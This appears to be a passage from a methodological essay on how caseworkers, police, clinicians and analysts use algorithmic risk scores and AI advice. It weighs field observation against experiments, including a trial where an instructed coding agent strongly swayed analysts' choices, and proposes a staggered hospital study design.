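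But nobody records the remark about the phone in the file, while the score of 17 is recorded because the form has a box for it. This matters most to the mother, who can show the investigator a new inhaler but can't respond to a concern that nobody has raised. If the investigator asked about the phone, the mother might explain that she works nights in a hospital ward where she can't take calls, and that her son rings his grandmother downstairs. Or the investigator might learn that the boy is alone until morning. Either answer would be more useful to the county than anything it learned from discussing the score.

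The county may have good reasons to withhold some things. If the investigator quoted the boy's words, the mother might work out who had called, and the boy might get into trouble for talking. But the investigator could ask how the boy reaches an adult at night without saying why she wants to know. To do that, she would have to know about the remark, which isn't in the file she received.

If the screener had closed the report and the boy had later come to harm, an inquiry would probably start by asking why she had ignored a score as high as 17. She might reply that the score predicts whether a court will remove a child from home, and that a visit about an inhaler would have achieved little. That could be true, but she would find it hard to prove that she had thought so at the time.

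### A record that separates the two kinds of reason

The simplest remedy is for the screener to write down her decision before she sees the score. The software could require three steps:

1. The screener enters a provisional decision and, in a sentence, her main reason for it.
2. The software shows the score and any listed factors, and logs when she opens them.
3. The screener enters her final decision and says what, if anything, changed her mind.

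In the invented referral, the first entry would read "Investigate: says he can't phone his mother at night." A reviewer who later found "Score 17" as the final reason could see that the screener had already decided to investigate. The investigator would also have the remark. Other combinations would point to other conclusions:

| Before the score | After the score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
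| Investigate, because of the remark | Investigate, because of the score | The score is only the stated reason |
| Close | Investigate, because of the score | The score helped to produce the decision |
| Close | Investigate, because of a new fact from a phone call | The fact produced it, though the score may have prompted the call |
| Close, because the earlier reports are old | Close, because the earlier reports are old | The objection was not invented to explain away the score |

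The record would have weaknesses. A screener who knows that reviewers will read her first entry may keep it vague, or write whatever she expects the score to support. Her first reason may also be a rationalisation of a feeling she can't put into words. Writing a decision down may make her less willing to change it, and the Douglas County teams were already reluctant to reconsider. An agency could limit these problems by asking for the extra entry in only a random tenth of reports, which would be enough to show how often the two kinds of reason differ.

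Who reads the record also matters. Sohn and colleagues warn against turning drivers' hidden work into another set of metrics or into surveillance. If managers used first entries to find out who disagreed with the tool, screeners would soon learn to write safe ones. Screeners would be more likely to write honestly if the entries went to a reviewer outside the line of management, although this might not reassure everyone.

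With enough cases, a reviewer can compare the reasons people give with the pattern of their decisions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that when judges depart from a recommendation, they often do so because they penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool does. If a judge said that he departed from the tool because of defendants' family circumstances, but his departures closely followed the charge, a reviewer would have good grounds to question him. The method works better for a judge's general habits than for a single case. Even for general habits, half of the variation in how often judges followed the tool was unrelated to anything RAND knew about them.

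Other workplaces would need different records. In the neonatal unit, staff could note when they first became worried and the baby's usual score. A reviewer could then see whether the suspicion came before the spike, and whether a 3 was unusual for that baby on that night. The Dutch police would need only a line on each slide naming the source of the advice, and a list of the predictions the officers had left out. Managers who saw the same spreadsheet named as the source every week would have learned that they were no longer following the software.

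## How far can field studies be trusted?

Waardenburg kept returning to a Dutch police station for two and a half years, which is how she found that intelligence officers had replaced the police software's predictions with their own advice. Someone designing an experiment on the software would have tested how people responded to its predictions, and would probably not have thought to check whether people still received them. Penda Health likewise had to send staff to its clinics to learn that some clinicians wrote up their notes late.

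Observation is the best way to find things that nobody knew to look for. Researchers who prefer it also argue that a sound experiment can be of little use to a hospital. For example, an explanation might improve the choices of doctors who read it in a quiet room, but it can't help on a ward where nobody opens it.

Researchers who prefer experiments worry more about whether field studies can establish causes. Someone who watches a doctor read a list of reasons and then reject the advice can't know what the doctor would have done without the list. An experimenter can randomly assign who sees the list, use the same cases with known answers for everyone, and plant a dangerous error that nobody could risk with real patients. Other researchers can then repeat the test. Duke's staff used Sepsis Watch for years without anyone learning how much the model, the nurses and the monthly committee each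 helped.

Experimenters' main worry about field studies is that they can misidentify the cause of what happens at work. Observers worry that laboratory experiments, even when they identify the cause correctly, may describe effects that don't occur outside the laboratory. A randomized trial in a workplace can avoid both mistakes, as Grimon and Mills's did for the effect of seeing a risk score, but such trials are rare.

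### Problems in Douglas County and elsewhere

The recordings from Douglas County are some of the best evidence on how people talk about risk scores, but they also show most of the problems of fieldwork. The county had helped develop its tool and agreed to let researchers film the meetings. An agency whose staff ignored its tool, or whose managers feared a scandal, would have had less reason to agree. Individuals also choose whether to take part, and only 17 percent of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss approached gave her an interview. Researchers therefore know most about people and agencies that are comfortable being watched, and these may use their tools more carefully than others.

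The county filmed 52 meetings but properly saved only 41 of the recordings. Losing a fifth of the meetings does little harm if the faults were random. The research assistants told speakers apart by details such as clothing, so they could not identify the same person across meetings. Several complaints about the tool may therefore have come from a single sceptical caseworker who attended many meetings.

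Caseworkers also knew about the cameras. One asked whether this was part of the research, and a colleague replied, "Yes, this is why they're watching us." Wildeman and colleagues doubt that the caseworkers censored themselves much, because they did not know what the researchers wanted to find out and kept chatting about their personal interests. But caseworkers who chat freely may still give fuller reasons than usual for closing a report on a child.

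The article came out in January 2026 but describes meetings from soon after the tool's launch. Since then, the county has updated the model, teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic, and the share of reports they screened in fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025, as the agency tried to address over-reporting of families of colour. The article is therefore better evidence about how people receive a new tool than about how the county works today. At Penda, the software changed during the study, when engineers made it faster.

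Wildeman and colleagues could tell that caseworkers were wrong about criminal records only because they knew the model's inputs. If the model had been confidential, they might have mistaken the same remarks for insight. Epic's sepsis model, for example, is proprietary. Outside researchers could compare its alerts with patient outcomes, but a field researcher who hears a nurse's theory about why an alert fired may have no way to check it.

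To protect families, the researchers agreed with the county not to share the transcripts and to destroy the data when the agreement ends. They have published their analysis code, but outsiders have no data to run it on. A reader who suspects that the caseworkers' objections were better than they appear in the article can check only the passages it quotes.

People who classify the same interview passages often disagree. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital staff trying out a planning tool, four researchers separately sorted the same passages into categories. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They wanted more than 0.67 and got between 0.44 and 0.62. After they revised the categories, agreement was still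 only 0.42 to 0.55, and they settled the rest by discussion. The Douglas County researchers also analysed their transcripts twice, independently, and resolved the disagreements among themselves. Both teams took care, but another team might have sorted some passages differently.

Interviews also depend on memory. When Cheng and colleagues asked Allegheny's workers why racial gaps were smaller in their decisions than in the tool's, the workers had to explain a pattern across thousands of past cases. Their answers were plausible, but nobody can remember the reasons for that many decisions. One Allegheny screener was wrong about whether the score had ever changed a recommendation, and the researchers discovered this only because they were in the room when it did.

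Most of these studies also cover a single site, which is enough to establish that something happens but not how often. Officers at the station Waardenburg studied quietly replaced a tool's advice with their own, but the study can't show how many other stations do the same. Effects can also vary between sites, as closely related risk scores had different effects in different counties.

### Studying a system without seeing its code

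A researcher who can't see a tool's code can still study much of how it works in practice. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, discusses the anthropologist Nick Seaver's *Algorithms as culture* (2017). Seaver observes that social scientists who write about "algorithms" are often studying a larger system that includes the algorithm, such as a search engine or predictive policing system. A researcher can talk to the engineers, managers and users, who are as much a part of that system as the code.

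Seaver proposes several tactics for an outsider with only partial access. One is to scavenge evidence from public talks, press statements, job advertisements and casual conversations. Another is to treat the terms of access as evidence, noting who refuses what and on what grounds. For example, the Dutch data scientists who would not show the intelligence officers which variables mattered revealed how little they thought the officers needed to know.

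He also advises treating an interview as part of life in the organisation, because what an engineer tells a visitor depends partly on what the company lets engineers say. He warns against assuming that everyone in an organisation will say the same thing. For example, Allegheny County's web page and the tool's developers give different accounts of what the score predicts.

Christin, who also compared courts and newsrooms, proposed three research strategies in *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (2020). The first, algorithmic refraction, is named after the way a prism bends light. The researcher follows a tool into an organisation and records how people, procedures and the tool's effects change along the way. The Dutch predictions are a good example, since they reached managers as a short list with suspects' names attached.

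The second strategy, algorithmic comparison, is to look for similarities and differences between systems or settings. It was useful in Lebovitz and colleagues' study of three radiology departments. If they had studied only breast imaging, they might have concluded that radiologists ignore unexplained marks, but the lung radiologists examined them.

In the third, algorithmic triangulation, the researcher uses algorithms to gather material about people. *The Ethnographer and the Algorithm*, deblnia's reader's notes on the article, lists three old problems of fieldwork that this might ease: knowing when further observation adds nothing new (saturation), allowing for the researcher's own position, and leaving the field. For example, someone studying video bloggers could stop looking for interviewees once the platform kept recommending people she had already met. Hospital software offers fewer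 such opportunities, though a log of dismissed alerts would help a researcher decide which ones to ask about.

These methods can establish who uses a tool, what they think it does, how its output is passed on and who is held accountable for it, but not how accurate the tool is or why it gave one family a score of 19. Access to the code would help with those last two questions, but it would not replace fieldwork. *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017) finds that Wikipedia's automated systems baffle people who have not learned how the organisation works, even though its strong open-source culture makes most of the software public.

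### When the prediction is wrong

Researchers on a ward can't easily measure how often clinicians follow a bad prediction, because it may take weeks for anyone to discover that it was bad. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, in which researchers deliberately made the predictions bad. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the X-rays and case descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure. For each patient, a model rated the likelihood of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition).

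Without help, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. The researchers also used models they had trained to be biased. One of these gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing the heatmaps did not prevent this drop.

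This is strong evidence that showing a model's reasons doesn't guarantee that professionals will catch its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because a heatmap takes some interpretation. A sentence such as "rated high because the patient is over 80" might have worked better.

The clinicians were also using an unfamiliar model to judge written cases. At work they could have examined the patient, asked a radiologist and, after a few weeks, perhaps noticed that the tool flagged possible pneumonia in everyone over 80. The trial could not show whether they would have noticed in time.

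### What doctors look at and what they praise

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, published in 2024 by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, came closer to the conditions of a ward. Nineteen intensive-care doctors worked in a hospital simulation suite with a mannequin for a patient, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. They wore glasses that recorded where they looked. In each scenario, a nurse asked how much fluid and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure the patient should get over the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, either safe or deliberately unsafe, with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor kept or changed the doses.

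The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra looks were at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but with so few doctors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one. The lowest-rated explanation, a list of influential cases from the training data, scored 1.4. Allowing for its size on the screen, it drew more looks than the other three, perhaps because it had the most text. Attention is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a doctor may stare at a paragraph because it is confusing.

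The study by Nagendran and colleagues was not a fair test of whether explanations expose bad advice. They showed doctors the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of a scenario, so reading the explanations carefully might not have helped. For the blood-pressure drug, doctors' final doses were about seven times as far from the unsafe recommendations as from the safe ones, which suggests that they recognised the unsafe ones anyway.

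The simulation also left out colleagues and the chance to watch a patient over several hours. Nagendran and colleagues accept this, but argue that these features make an experiment in a real hospital nearly impossible to standardise, so it would need a prohibitively large sample. That is a good reason to start in a simulation suite, but studies in real hospitals are still needed because consulting colleagues was a large part of how Duke's doctors and nurses dealt with Sepsis Watch.

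The nurse-scheduling study, from October 2026, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Its 16 participants, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, all worked at one hospital. Each looked at two sets of six suggested changes to a shift plan. In one set, every suggestion came with a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eleven participants found the reasons meaningful and useful, and several said they felt more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.5 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.4 of the six without.

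Eye-tracking showed that when the advice panel contained reasons, the typical participant spent 24 percent of the time looking at it, up from 19 percent. Time spent looking at the shift plan fell from 71 to 64 percent. Rollwagen and colleagues take this to mean that people used the reasons as reassurance instead of checking the plan. They may be right, but a panel with more words takes longer to read, and participants still spent most of their time looking at the plan. Three people did not notice the reasons at all, even though they were in a quiet room with no other tasks.

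The plan covered 22 fictitious nurses, so the study could not capture how a real ward manager would weigh the software's reasons against what she knows about her staff, such as who needs Sundays off and who will complain about a third night shift. Rollwagen and colleagues call for longer studies in real workplaces. They cite one, of a scheduling tool used with 156 nurses, in which nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But nurses who were already satisfied may have been more willing to read the explanations.

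### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Companies that give their experts an AI agent usually assume the experts still make the important decisions, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. The analysts had to assess whether an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative was effective and recommend whether to expand or end it.

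*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices the analysts had to make, each between two reasonable options. For instance, they had to decide whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers instructed the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

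Analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. About 86 percent therefore picked a given option when the agent favoured it, and about 14 percent picked it when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin flip thus moved their choices by 72 percentage points, which matches the effect the researchers estimated. The agent's leanings on these four choices alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the analysts' final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

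When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An interviewer would have heard sensible reasons and no sign that a coin flip had settled most of the analysis. The researchers could detect its influence only because they had flipped the coins themselves.

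This is a serious warning for researchers who rely on interviews. The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything, because a good argument can justify a choice no matter who thought of it first. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

The analysts in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) were unusually easy to influence. They knew the statistical methods but not the subject, nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the agent gave its view first on about three-quarters of the choices. Many probably had no prior opinion. Even so, when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time.

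The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, but an effect of 72 points is too large for the late registration to explain. The trial could not reproduce an analyst's usual surroundings. An agronomist who had to defend her choice of measure to colleagues in her own field might have been harder to sway, or she might have repeated the agent's arguments to them as well.

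### A study of one hospital tool

A hospital could combine the strengths of both kinds of research. In this invented example, 12 of its wards already use a tool that estimates each patient's chance of an emergency return within 30 days of discharge. Doctors see the estimate every morning when they decide whom to send home, but it comes with no reasons. The hospital now wants to add a short list of them.

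Instead of switching on the list everywhere at once, the hospital divides the wards at random into four groups of three and adds the list to one group every two months:

| Wards | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Score | Score and reasons | Score and reasons | Score and reasons | Score and reasons |
| Group B | Score | Score | Score and reasons | Score and reasons | Score and reasons |
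| Group C | Score | Score | Score | Score and reasons | Score and reasons |
| Group D | Score | Score | Score | Score | Score and reasons |

Introducing the reasons in stages helps separate their effect from other changes over the year. For example, suppose emergency returns in group A fall from 14 to 11 per 100 discharges when the reasons appear, while returns on the other wards fall from 14 to 12 over the same months. Something else probably caused two points of group A's three-point fall, leaving one for the reasons. The 12 wards can be assigned to this schedule in 369,600 ways, whereas the three Portuguese job centres could be chosen in only 20, so an unlucky draw is less likely to explain a clear result. Doctors who move between wards could still weaken the comparison by taking what they have learned with them.

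In a randomly chosen tenth of cases, the doctor enters a provisional decision and the main reason for it before the software displays anything, then enters a final decision afterwards. Nagendran and colleagues recorded doses in the same way. Comparing this tenth with the rest shows whether writing down a first decision changes what doctors do.

The hospital has to check that it will collect enough of the informative cases. If each ward makes 8 discharge decisions a day for 300 days, that is 28,800 decisions, and a tenth is 2,880. If the doctor's first decision conflicts with the score in 15 percent of those, there are 432 disagreements, about 216 with reasons on the screen and 216 without. The standard error of the difference between two such groups, in the share where the doctor ends up right, is about:

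√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 216 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 216) ≈ 0.048, or nearly 5 percentage points

Only a difference of about 10 points or more would be detectable, and variation between wards would make the estimate even less precise. Asking for a first decision in a third of cases would reduce the standard error to under 3 points but would require more typing. The hospital would also need experienced doctors to review the cases of patients who stayed, without knowing what the screen showed, because nobody can observe what would have happened if those patients had gone home.

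The software logs usage throughout the study, and a researcher spends several mornings on each ward before and after the list arrives. She notes what doctors tell nurses, patients and one another, and asks about particular decisions within an hour of their being made. Because the logs also cover the mornings when she is absent, they show how much her presence affects what doctors do. If doctors open the reasons for 30 percent of patients when she is there and 12 percent when she is not, they are more diligent than usual while she watches.

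| Part of the study | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Usage logs | Doctors open the reasons, or leave them closed more often on busy mornings |
| Observation | Doctors use the reasons to persuade colleagues, reassure patients or defend a decision |
| Decisions before and after the display | Seeing the display changes decisions, and the stated reason did or did not come first |
| Staggered introduction | Adding the reasons improves decisions or patients' outcomes |

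Before the study starts, the hospital should agree not to change the model for ten months. If a safety fault forces an update, every ward should get it on the same day. The hospital should also let a second team re-analyse the records on its own secure computers before they are destroyed, so that the findings can be checked while patients' privacy is protected.

This plan would not show whether the reasons help doctors catch dangerous mistakes, because such mistakes may be too rare to study in ten months. To test that, the researchers could plant wrong scores in old cases and have the same doctors work through them for an afternoon in a simulation room. They could then check the ward logs to see whether the doctors who caught those mistakes ever open the reasons during a normal morning.
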